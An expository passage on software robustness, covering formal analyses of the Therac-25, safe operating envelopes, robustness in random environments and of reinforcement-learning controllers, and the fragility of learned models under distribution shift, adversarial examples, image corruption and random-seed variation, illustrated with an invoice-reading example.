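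Their main example is a model of a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, whose overdoses killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine fires either an electron beam or X-rays. In X-ray mode, the current is roughly 100 times as high, and a part called the spreader moves into the beam to weaken it. The model consists of the operator's interface, a beam setter that controls the mode, and the spreader. The safety property P requires the machine to be in electron mode whenever it delivers a beam with the spreader out of place.

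In a normal treatment, the operator presses the X or E key to choose the mode, Enter to confirm it and B to fire. A model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, confirms that M‖E ⊨ P.

Suppose the operator wants electrons but presses X by mistake. She makes a sensible correction, pressing Up to go back, then E, Enter and B, so the full trace is ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩. Pressing X puts the machine in X-ray mode with the spreader in place. When she presses E, the spreader moves out and the beam setter starts switching to electrons, which takes time. If she presses B before the switch is complete, the patient receives a beam at X-ray strength with no spreader in the way. This can't happen in a normal treatment, because she chooses the mode only once.

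In the redesigned interface, B fires the beam only after the setter has finished switching. The operator can still make the same mistake and correct it in the same way, but she may have to wait a moment before firing. Ordinary verification might not show that the redesign solved this problem. If the designer checks the new machine against every possible operator, the checker may return some other dangerous sequence, and the designer still won't know whether the old one is safe.

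Zhang and colleagues instead subtracted the robustness of the old design from that of the new one. Their tool took just under a second to find three groups of traces that only the redesign tolerates, including ⟨X, Up, E, Enter, B⟩. The reverse subtraction left nothing, so the redesign also tolerates everything the original did. Two designs can't always be ranked this way, because each may tolerate something the other does not.

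Whether a program tolerates an environment also depends on the property. The original model tolerates the opposite correction, ⟨E, Up, X, Enter, B⟩, because P forbids only overdoses. It does not tolerate this correction under a stronger property that also forbids firing the electron beam with the spreader in place, which would give the patient too little radiation.

A second case study, on network protocols, shows that a loose property can mislead. The researchers compared a naive protocol, which assumes a perfect channel, with the alternating bit protocol, which labels messages 0 and 1 in turn and resends each one until the matching acknowledgement arrives. They expected the naive protocol to tolerate no deviations, but the tool returned four groups of traces in which the channel corrupted the label. The property required only that inputs and outputs alternate, so corrupted labels did not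 violate it.

For the alternating bit protocol, the tool returned 107 groups, and the researchers could explain 99 of them by lost, duplicated or corrupted messages. In the other eight, the sender received an acknowledgement that the receiver never sent. The researchers present this as a previously unknown strength of the protocol, but that may be too generous because they used the same loose property.

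### Safe envelopes and the cost of finding them

Engineers in aviation and robotics use the term "operating envelope" for the boundary of the conditions in which a system stays safe. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik et al., 2023) gives the term an exact meaning for state machines. A deviation d is a set of arrows added to the diagram of the environment E, which produces E_d. The system tolerates d if E_d, combined with the controlling program C, still satisfies P. The definition covers only added arrows, because removing an arrow from a safe system cannot violate a safety property.

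Two extra arrows can each be safe alone but unsafe together, which can't happen with traces. Suppose a rule allows an action at most twice, and the environment normally performs it once. Either arrow might let the environment perform it a second time, but with both it might perform it three times. So a system doesn't always have a single largest safe deviation. Meira-Góes and colleagues therefore define Δ as the set of all maximal deviations, where a safe deviation is maximal if adding any other arrow would make the system unsafe. Each maximal deviation describes one safe envelope. Engineers can also supply a constraint that excludes physically impossible deviations, and the envelopes are then maximal within that constraint.

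Trying every set of extra arrows would find the envelopes, but the number of sets doubles with each possible extra arrow. An operator's routine with five states and five keys has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible arrows, since each key could lead from any state to any state. If the normal routine uses five of them, each of the other 120 may be present or absent, which gives 2¹²⁰ sets, or about 10³⁶.

Meira-Góes and colleagues start by adding every possible arrow to the normal environment at once. They combine this chaotic environment with C and P, then look for ways to keep the result out of its error states by removing arrows. They may remove only the arrows they added, because the normal environment has to stay intact. This is a standard problem in control theory, and each solution leaves a set of arrows that the system tolerates. They collect these sets and discard any that is contained in a larger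 one.

In the worst case this still takes exponential time. The plain algorithm failed to finish within five minutes on any of the seven case-study models. A version that skips redundant combinations handled each of them in under five seconds on a laptop. The largest controller, for a pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief, had 105 states. (The analysis showed that the pump was not robust to somebody unplugging it during treatment.) These times are encouraging, but the models are tiny compared with real software such as a payment program, which needs more than 105 states just to store the day of the year.

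Meira-Góes and colleagues also compared the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20, which had no known record of injuring patients. The Therac-20 had hardware interlocks that blocked the X-ray beam until the flattener (this paper's name for the part that makes X-rays safe) had rotated into place. The makers left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 because they considered them expensive. Both models satisfy the safety property as long as the nurse follows the normal routine, so ordinary verification does not distinguish them.

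Comparing the envelopes showed that the Therac-20 was strictly more robust than the Therac-25, because it tolerated a nurse who typed "e", perhaps pressed Enter, then pressed Up and typed "x". On the Therac-25, that nurse could fire the X-ray beam before the flattener was in place. The researchers then changed the terminal to ignore all keys from when it displays "beam ready" until the turntable has stopped. This change to the software alone made the Therac-25 model exactly as robust as the Therac-20.

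In the 2023 model, the dangerous correction is from electrons to X-rays, whereas in the 2020 model it was from X-rays to electrons. Both papers cite Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation of the accidents, but their models differ in which part is slow. The beam setter lags behind the spreader in the 2020 model, and the flattener lags behind the beam in the 2023 model. An engineer who trusted the 2020 model would conclude that changing from electrons to X-rays, which is fatal in the 2023 model, could not cause an overdose. Both calculations can be correct for their own models, but to learn about the real machine, an engineer has to find out which of its parts are slow.

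### Random environments

A state machine shows what can happen but not how likely it is. A drone in gusty wind could follow almost any path, so a list of possible paths is of little use. Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2023), in *A Framework to Measure the Robustness of Programs in the Unpredictable Environment*, therefore added probabilities. In their model, the program and the environment take turns changing a shared set of data. The program reads the current values and updates some of them, possibly making a random choice, and then the environment changes the data at random. Each step produces a probability distribution over the possible states of the data, and the sequence of distributions describes how the system behaves over time.

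Their running example has three connected water tanks. The program controls a pump that fills the first tank and another that empties the third. A separate pipe also feeds the third tank, at a rate the program can neither control nor observe directly. The aim is to keep the water at level 10 on a scale from 0 to 20. If the level in the first or third tank is more than 0.5 from the target, the program adjusts that tank's pump by a fifth of the maximum flow. The uncontrolled flow varies around a fixed average in one scenario and drifts in the other, where each value is a random step from the last.

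To compare the scenarios, Castiglioni and colleagues give each state of the data a penalty ρ between 0 and 1. A water level of 12 is 2 away from the target, out of a possible 10, so its penalty is 0.2. When they compare two states, they count only how much worse the second is than the first:

max(ρ(d₂) − ρ(d₁), 0)

They extend this to whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average difference achievable by pairing the outcomes of one distribution with those of the other. In practice, they simulate the program many times in each environment, sort the penalties and compare them in order. With only two runs in each, penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 in the first environment and 0.1 and 0.4 in the second would give differences of 0 and 0.2, and so a distance of 0.1. They repeat this at chosen times and score the program by the largest result, optionally giving less weight to later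 times.

In 1,000 simulated runs of each scenario, the water levels averaged close to 10, but they generally varied more when the flow drifted, which the averages alone don't show.

Castiglioni and colleagues distinguish two ways a program can cope with a disturbance. They call a drone's program adaptable if the drone returns to its path within a set time after a gust blows it off course, and reliable if the drone barely leaves its path despite the gust. Neither word has its usual engineering meaning here. The distinction is useful because a brief departure from the path may be harmless over a field but disastrous beside a building.

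Their measure is also relative, so a program that controls the tanks equally badly in both environments has a distance of zero, which looks like perfect robustness. Checking whether the program does its job at all requires comparing its behaviour with a specification, which the framework also allows.

### Learned controllers

The 2020 and 2023 methods need state machines for both the program and its environment. Nobody has a usable state machine for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose actions that earn a high score. Such a controller is typically a neural network, which is hard to analyse. It may also fail outside the simulator, where friction, weight and steering are never quite the same.

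In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea of a tolerated set to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They represent a deviation as a change in the simulator's numerical settings, and define a controller's tolerance as the largest set of settings under which every possible run meets a requirement. In CarRun, one of their test systems, a simulated racing car must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. Two settings determine how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands, with normal values of 20.0 and 0.5. The researchers write the requirement in a logic that gives each run a margin, which is positive if the car stayed within its limits throughout and negative if it ever broke them.

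They look for the smallest change in the settings that can cause a violation, reasoning that small changes are the most likely in practice. They consider it intractable to compute the whole set of tolerated environments for a neural network in a random environment. The upper layer of their search proposes new settings, and the lower layer runs simulations with them to find the worst case. The results guide the next proposal.

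The margin alone sometimes gives the search little guidance. Two changed settings of the car, almost equally far from normal, had nearly the same worst-case margins, 0.130 and 0.125. But the car's worst run under the first setting had a similarity of 0.900 to its worst run under normal settings, compared with 0.995 for the second, where 1 means the same direction. Because learned controllers tend to fit their training conditions too closely, Zhang and colleagues took the lower similarity as a sign that a violation was near, and added similarity to the search as an optional heuristic.

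They tested the method on six simulated systems and compared it with a one-layer search, which used existing tools and combined distance and margin into a single score. They ran each method three times per system, with up to 10,000 simulations per run. The table gives the distance from the normal settings to the nearest violation each method found, so lower numbers are better.

| System | One-layer search | Two-layer search | Two-layer search with heuristic |
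|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | not possible | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

In all four systems where both searches found violations, the plain two-layer search found one closer to the normal settings than the one-layer search did, although the difference for the water tank is negligible. The heuristic helped in four systems and made the result worse in two. With three runs per system, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The LunarLander result is the most worrying, because the two-layer search found a violation very close to the normal settings while the one-layer search found none, so an engineer with only the older tools might have thought the controller was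 safe.

The main weakness of any such search, as with fuzzing, is that finding no failures proves very little. The 2020 and 2023 methods do give guarantees, but only about their models.

The definition of tolerance is also strict, because a single bad run counts as a violation, however improbable it is. A controller that fails once in a million runs is treated the same as one that fails every other run. Zhang and colleagues leave a probabilistic version for later work.

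### The need for a model and a property

All of these methods need a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not go wrong. The model may be a diagram of a nurse's keystrokes, a set of equations for water flow, or a simulator with adjustable settings. The analysis does not cover anything the model leaves out. The Ariane 5 partners kept the new trajectory out of the specification, so anyone analyzing the software from that document would have had no reason to try higher velocities.

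The choice of property matters just as much. The methods of 2020 and 2023 handle only safety properties. A radiation machine that accepted every keystroke but never fired would be useless, yet it would satisfy its safety property in any environment. Ruling it out takes a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. Both papers leave these properties for future work.

The model does not have to contain the deviation, however. Suppose an engineer at the accounts office models a supplier as someone who writes an invoice on a certain day and then sends a date to the program. In the normal environment, a supplier who writes on 4 March sends 04/03/2026. Even if the engineer has never thought about American dates, the method of Meira-Góes and colleagues considers every arrow missing from the model, including the one on which that supplier sends 03/04/2026. Adding this arrow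 makes the program pay on the wrong day, so no safe envelope includes it.

This partly answers the objection that nobody can test for a situation they haven't anticipated, since the tool can combine familiar elements in ways the engineer did not foresee. But it would also consider a supplier who writes an invoice on 4 March and dates it 17/09/2026, along with hundreds of other errors, and somebody would have to decide which of them matter. And if the engineer's model begins when the invoice arrives and doesn't record the day the supplier wrote it, nothing in the model contradicts the program's reading of 3 April, so the analysis finds no fault.

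## What changed when programs were learned from data

An engineer who suspects the invoice program is wrong can at least read its day-first rule. Suppose the accounts office replaces it with a program that reads scanned invoices and works out when to pay them. Nobody could write rules for every layout, typeface and stain, so the engineers collect 50,000 old invoices, with the payment dates clerks entered, and fit a neural network to most of them. A neural network is a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to bring the network's answers closer to the clerks'. The engineers keep the remaining invoices out of training and use them to measure how often the finished network is right.

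### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People call such a program probabilistic, but they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that its behaviour comes from data and that nobody has written a full specification. Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning precisely where they can't express the behaviour they want as program logic alone. In Kang's formula, S is missing. The engineers have examples of correct payments from one environment and hope whatever the network computes will also be correct in the next one.

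They may mean that engineers know only how often the program is correct. The network might date 98 per cent of the held-out invoices correctly, but nobody can say in advance which ones it will get wrong. The old program also made errors once the Ohio invoices arrived, but anyone could use its rule to work out which dates it would misread.

Language models often give different outputs for the same input, partly because they pick each word at random from a weighted list. A network with fixed weights that does the same arithmetic in the same order is deterministic. If an image classifier of this kind gives a picture a 0.97 probability of being a panda, it will give that picture the same probability on every run.

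| Program | Behaviour fitted to data | Correctness known only as a rate | Output can vary between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-first invoice program | No | No | No |
| Hand-written program that shuffles quiz questions | No | No | Yes |
| Image classifier with fixed weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language model that picks words at random | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Running the same test 100 times shows how much a program's output varies between runs, but a deterministic network that misreads an invoice will misread it all 100 times. The term "probabilistic software" is most useful for programs with a learned component, whether or not their output varies, because engineers know their correctness only as a rate.

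### What classical methods lose

The Ariane 5 inquiry board wanted engineers to list the assumptions in the flight software. The invoice network probably depends on assumptions too, such as that dates begin with the day, but they are spread over millions of weights, none of which refers to a date. Earlier researchers had interpreted a network's individual units, the small calculations that make it up, by collecting the images to which each unit responded most strongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same for random mixtures of units in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and these collections made just as much sense. A unit is therefore a poor substitute for a line of code, which a reader can usually interpret by itself.

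Testers of hand-written software also save work by sorting inputs into classes that the program treats alike. The day-first rule divides American dates into those it rejects, those it gets right by luck and those it silently misreads, so testing one date of each kind is enough. The network has no such rule from which testers could work out the classes, so they can't assume that it will treat an invoice on blue paper like one on white paper.

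A learned component also rarely stops when an input is unfamiliar. A classifier trained on a thousand categories will choose one of them for any picture, including a photograph of an invoice. Its confidence is not a dependable warning. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that networks give wrong answers with high confidence to specially altered images. If the office scans a takeaway menu by mistake and the network returns a payment date, the program has neither crashed nor hung, so no timeout or circuit breaker will respond.

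Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) list such detectors and estimates of a model's uncertainty among the requirements for a trustworthy system. Their performance varies between datasets. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposed a method for detecting the errors of a model that links images to text. It outperformed other methods on newly collected photographs and on artificially damaged ones, but a simple check of the model's own confidence did better on a set of natural photographs known to be hard for classifiers.

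Learned programs are also harder to repair. A programmer could have protected Ariane 5's faulty conversion without changing the rest of the program. When the network misreads a date, the error does not come from any single weight. The engineers can add similar invoices to the training data and retrain the network, but this may also change its other answers. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". After retraining, the engineers cannot easily show that any of the old test results still hold.

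### A change in the mix of inputs

The network can also get worse when nobody changes it. Suppose it is right on 98 per cent of typed invoices and 70 per cent of handwritten ones, and that a tenth of the office's invoices are handwritten. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 per cent

Then the company starts buying from market traders, and half of its invoices are handwritten:

0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 70 = 84 per cent

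Errors rise from 48 to 160 per thousand invoices because the operational profile has changed. The code, the weights and the failure rate for each kind of invoice are the same as before. The change is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

Nobody could have predicted the fall if the engineers had reported only the overall accuracy of 95.2 per cent. A network that correctly reads 99 per cent of typed invoices and 61 per cent of handwritten ones scores 95.2 per cent when a tenth of the invoices are handwritten, but 80 per cent when half are. A network that reads both kinds equally well would stay at 95.2 per cent. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind distinguishes the two networks if the test includes enough invoices of each. A test of 300 invoices would include only about 30 handwritten ones. If the network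 read 21 of them correctly, its true accuracy on handwritten invoices could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 85 per cent.

This shift is mild, because both groups were in the test and the network reads each as well as before. Invoices in Arabic script would form a group with no measured failure rate. Engineers also have to think of a group before they can measure its failure rate, and some failures occur on inputs that people can't tell apart from ordinary ones.

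### Adversarial examples

In a 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network classify x + r differently, while keeping every pixel value within its allowed range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an optimisation method that approximates it. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

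One of the networks they tested was AlexNet, which sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images that was then becoming the standard test of image classifiers. In a set of 64 examples, the average change was about 0.65 per cent of the range of a pixel value. People could hardly see the change, but AlexNet classified every altered picture shown in the paper as an ostrich, whatever its subject. The researchers wrote that for every network and every image they tried, they had found a barely visible change that caused the network to misclassify the image.

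Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes designed to mislead it. In one experiment, a network still identified 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly after so much noise was added that the digits were hardly readable. Changes about a sixteenth as large, designed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this mainly to the linear nature of networks, which largely add up weighted inputs. For example, if a score adds up 150,000 pixel values, a faint change to each value might move the total by 0.0001. The total rises by 15 if every change pushes it upward, but typically moves by about 0.04 if the directions are random, because most of the changes cancel out.

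The most surprising result was that an example made to fool one network often fooled others, including networks trained on different images. Among six networks for handwritten digits, examples made for one fooled another from 2 to 87 per cent of the time, so the claim that a "relatively large fraction" carried over describes some pairs much better than others. But even partial transfer weakens N-version programming, since networks trained separately may share errors that an outsider can trigger.

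The discovery showed that a network can pass a large random test and still fail on images almost identical to those in the test. Unlike the payment program's jump at the £10,000 limit, which the office set, these failures occur at boundaries nobody chose. Szegedy and colleagues also noted that random sampling around an image rarely finds these examples. An office that handles only honest invoices may never meet one, but a supplier who wants early payment could look for them.

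More than a decade of work has not made learned models robust to small changes in an image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this a "toy" problem and judge it largely unsolved. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants.

### ImageNet, rebuilt and damaged

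Adversarial examples are made deliberately. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead tested whether classifiers would cope with new, unaltered photographs. They built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, hired workers through the same service to check them, and kept 10,000.

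Every classifier did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate model on the original set fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. A similar experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, produced drops of 3 to 15 points.

One natural suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. If so, the newest models, which had had the most tuning, should have lost the most. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet the results followed a line:

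new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. Chance could explain only a point or two of the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models generalized poorly to them.

Later work attributed most of the drop to how the new images were selected rather than to the models. The researchers had matched the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its category. This measure is noisy when few workers judge each image, so some images that scored well were less clear than their scores suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, remeasured the frequencies and corrected for the bias, which left only about 3.6 (±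 1.5) of the original 11.7 points unexplained. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), other researchers suspect that the two sets differ in how many images show several objects, for which scoring against one official label can be unfair.

The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that classifiers are fragile than it first appeared, but it is still good evidence that a score on one test set may not carry over to another. Experts tried to copy a test set, and the same programs scored at least 11 points lower on the copy. It took further studies to work out why. A company that uses a classifier has much less control over its images than those experts had.

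*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of images altered to imitate the effects of weather and cheap cameras. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including snow, fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. A model's score is its total error over the five levels as a percentage of AlexNet's, so a score of 100 means the model did as badly as AlexNet.

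ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, reduced the error rate on undamaged images by 45 per cent, from 43.5 to 23.9 per cent. The average error score on damaged images fell by only 23 per cent, from 100 to 76.7. Most of that gain came from ResNet-50's lower error rate on undamaged images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much the damage raised each model's error rate, they found negligible progress.

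*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes critics who argue that tests like ImageNet-C underestimate robustness in many applications. The tests assume that a model has no prior information about the damage, even if the same kind recurs. A camera with a scratched lens produces the same scratch in every picture, so its owner could adapt the model to it. The objection is fair, but it concerns programs that somebody adapts, or that adapt themselves, after the environment changes.

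*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) repeated the exercise with 11 openly available models that answer questions about images, using 133 kinds and degrees of damage. On a test of visual understanding, most of the mild damage was harmless, but the worst settings lowered scores by up to 34 points. How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much the damage affected the models. Severe darkening lowered the nine main models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild glass-like blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe kinds of damage. Testers therefore can't reliably sort images into "easy" and "hard" by eye. The models tested are fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

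### Hidden technical debt

Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote about a less visible part of the environment, the other software around a model. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work created later by shortcuts such as skipping tests to meet a deadline. Sculley's group argued that learned components have all the upkeep problems of ordinary code, plus others that come from their dependence on data.

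In one of its examples, a company changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, feeds a model both the old and new numbers. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies them, and the model's performance suffers. A compiler could have found such a dependency in ordinary code, but comparable tools for data were far less common.

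Even correcting a fault in the input can make a learned program less accurate. If the office's scanner has always cropped a few millimetres from the left edge of each page, the network has learned to read cropped pages. When the manufacturer fixes the scanner, the network receives better images but may read them worse. Other programs may also depend on the network's output without its engineers knowing. The paper also warned that when several models are combined, improving one can make the combination worse if its remaining errors become more like the others'. Shared errors undermine voting among redundant components in the same way.

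The 2015 paper drew on experience and did not measure how often these problems occur. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) takes a more systematic approach, comparing programs built on language models with other machine-learning software and with software that uses neither. It looks at self-admitted debt, the shortcuts that programmers acknowledge in their own comments. Researchers can count these comments, but the count is likely to miss the worst cases in the 2015 paper because programmers can't report dependencies they don't know about.

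### Models that differ only by chance

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This can cause problems even when the training data are sound. If all the office's old invoices come from British suppliers, a network could learn that the day always comes first, or that it comes first when the address is British. Nothing in the training data favours either version, and both score the same on held-out invoices, but they could give different dates for an invoice from Ohio.

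Underspecification, in which identically trained models fail in different ways, is distinct from the problem of misleading data. In one known case of misleading data, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Networks trained on such pictures would tend to share this flaw, because using the ink improves the test score.

The researchers looked for it by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance choices in training. They tested every copy on damaged and unfamiliar images. The table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across copies, both in percentage points.

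| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Severe pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Severe change in brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 | 0.2 |

The copies differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images was little help in predicting its score on damaged ones. A larger model, trained on far more images, did much better on the damaged images, but its copies also varied.

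The variation on pixelated images matters little in practice, because a classifier is of little use whether it scores 17 or 22 per cent. For objects in unusual settings, the variation was small. The medical tests matter more. Ten models for detecting eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and the increase was larger than chance would easily explain. For ten models of skin disease, the evidence of variation between skin types was weaker, and D'Amour and colleagues called it exploratory.

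Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a much wider spread in an artificial setting. They trained 278 small language models on made-up statements about the positions of cities, again changing only the seed. They then trained each model further on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that join cities. Each training example used four cities, either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and the final test mixed cities from both groups.

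After the first stage, all 278 models had training scores within 5 per cent of one another. On the mixed test, their best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Only two of the 15 models that did best in the end were among the 27 with the best early scores, so choosing models by early score hardly helped. Testing them on new examples of the kind they had trained on would not have helped either, because most models did well on those.

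The sevenfold range is not an estimate for commercial language models, which are much larger and learn from real text. But seeds also matter in more ordinary work. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) adapted language models to standard tasks with five seeds each. On the task most sensitive to the seed, accuracy had a standard deviation of about four percentage points (a variance of 18.22).

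For the accounts office, this means that a test result applies only to the set of weights that was tested. If the engineers run the same training code on the same invoices with a new seed, they get a different program. Even if it scores the same on held-out invoices, it may not treat Ohio the same way.

### The comparison with ordinary software

A sceptic could reply that hand-written programs have the same problems. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that security researchers already deal with subtle, non-deterministic bugs and with large codebases that are hard to interpret. Ariane 5's specification left out the trajectory, and the day-first program paid the Ohio supplier late without an error message. Even the paper on hidden debt uses a failure of hand-written code as a warning. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently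 because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

Learned components can also handle variation that no programmer could list, and the rebuilt ImageNet test allows a rough comparison with an older method. Recht and colleagues included Fisher vectors, the best approach before neural networks took over, which relies much more on features that people designed. It classified 35.1 per cent of the old images correctly and 24.1 per cent of the new ones. The best network lost about the same number of points but still got 72.2 per cent of the new images right. (The researchers' version of the older method performed well below its published results, but the network's lead is too large for that to matter much.) If the requirement is to recognise what is in a photograph, the network meets it far more often in both environments.

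The sceptic is right that incomplete requirements are an old problem and that a learned component can be the more robust choice. But its mistakes are harder to trace and correct. When the Ohio supplier complained, an engineer could read the day-first rule, work out which other payments were affected and correct the rule for American suppliers alone. With the network, she can fix the one payment, but she can't work out from the weights which other invoices it has misread. Large hand-written programs are also hard to understand, but an engineer can usually trace a wrong result through them step by step, and each step has a meaning that somebody intended.

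The two kinds of program also differ in how reliably they can reject an input. A programmer can make the date rule reject a month numbered 25 every time. But a detector for unfamiliar scans makes errors of its own, and it may make more of them on the scans that differ most from the training data.

The network's tolerance of variation also depends on its training data. If the 50,000 invoices include many from the United States, it may learn to use the supplier's address to interpret the date, without anyone writing that rule. There is no reason to expect this if all the invoices come from the office's usual suppliers. A sensible design for this office would probably use a network to find the date and the supplier's address on the scan, and a hand-written rule to decide which number is the month. The network will still misread some scans, but the engineers can inspect and correct the date rule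 separately.

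## New definitions of robustness for learned components

Even with a hand-written rule for dates, the accounts office depends on its network to read the digits. If the network misreads a handwritten 1 as a 7, the program treats an invoice dated 05/01/2026 as one dated 5 July and pays it six months late. Researchers have defined the robustness of such a component in three main ways: by the worst effect of a small change to an input, by the probability of failure under ordinary variation, and by the accuracy lost when inputs come from a new source. The same network can be robust under one definition and not under another.

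### A network that tells 1 from 7

Suppose a tiny network receives one measurement, the length x in millimetres of the stroke at the top of the digit, and calculates

f(x) = 5 × max(0, x − 1.9) − 5 × max(0, x − 2.1)

Each max term is one unit of the network and outputs zero until its input is positive. The result f is 0 for strokes up to 1.9 mm, rises to 1 at 2.1 mm and stays there. The program reads a 7 when f is above 0.5, meaning the stroke is longer than 2 mm, and otherwise reads a 1.

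The office's usual suppliers write their digits like this:

| Digit written | Top stroke | Number per 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 mm | 49 |
| 1 | 1.9 mm | 1 |
| 7 | 2.1 mm | 1 |
| 7 | 3.0 mm | 49 |

The network reads all of them correctly. Then the company takes on a supplier in Germany, where many people write a 1 with a long top stroke. This supplier's 1s have a top stroke of 2.5 mm, and the network reads them all as 7s.

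### Worst-case local robustness

Most research on adversarial examples uses a definition that Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, call local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀ if, for every input x,

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ F(x) = F(x₀)

Here F is the network's answer and ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs. No change smaller than δ, however unlikely or malicious, can alter the answer. (Many papers write ε for this distance.)

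Let δ be 0.2 mm, roughly how much a skipping pen might shorten a stroke. The network is locally robust at 3.0 mm because it classifies every stroke from 2.8 to 3.2 mm as a 7. It is not locally robust at 2.1 mm, because it classifies a stroke of 1.95 mm, which is within δ of 2.1 mm, as a 1. It is locally robust for 98 of the 100 usual digits.

The guarantee applies only to the inputs that somebody checked, and Mangal and colleagues note that testers usually pick these ad hoc. Global robustness requires the same condition at every possible input, which Mangal and colleagues consider too strong to be useful. If the input varies continuously, a component that sometimes answers 1 and sometimes 7 cannot meet this requirement, because its answer must switch somewhere and two inputs on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close.

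A locally robust answer can also be wrong. The network reads every stroke from 2.3 to 2.7 mm as a 7, so it is locally robust on the German 1s but misclassifies all of them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have guarantees, also distinguishes stable predictions from correct ones. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and stable.

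The choice of distance leaves many ordinary changes outside the guarantee. If a clerk puts a page in the scanner slightly crooked, a person can still read it easily. But thousands of pixels change by a large amount, so a guarantee for small changes to each pixel does not cover the crooked scan.

### What verification tools can prove

Running the network on 1,000 strokes between 2.8 and 3.2 mm would not prove anything about the strokes in between. Verification tools calculate with whole ranges instead. Over this range, the first unit outputs between 0.9 and 1.3 and the second between 0.7 and 1.1. A simple tool combines the extremes:

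lowest f = 5 × 0.9 − 5 × 1.1 = −1

highest f = 5 × 1.3 − 5 × 0.7 = 3

The tool can't rule out a value below 0.5, so it fails to prove that the network always classifies the input as a 7, even though f is 1 over the whole range. Both units receive the same x, so the first can't be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, but the tool doesn't account for this.

A more exact tool would notice that both units stay positive over the range, drop the max signs and simplify:

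f(x) = 5(x − 1.9) − 5(x − 2.1) = 1

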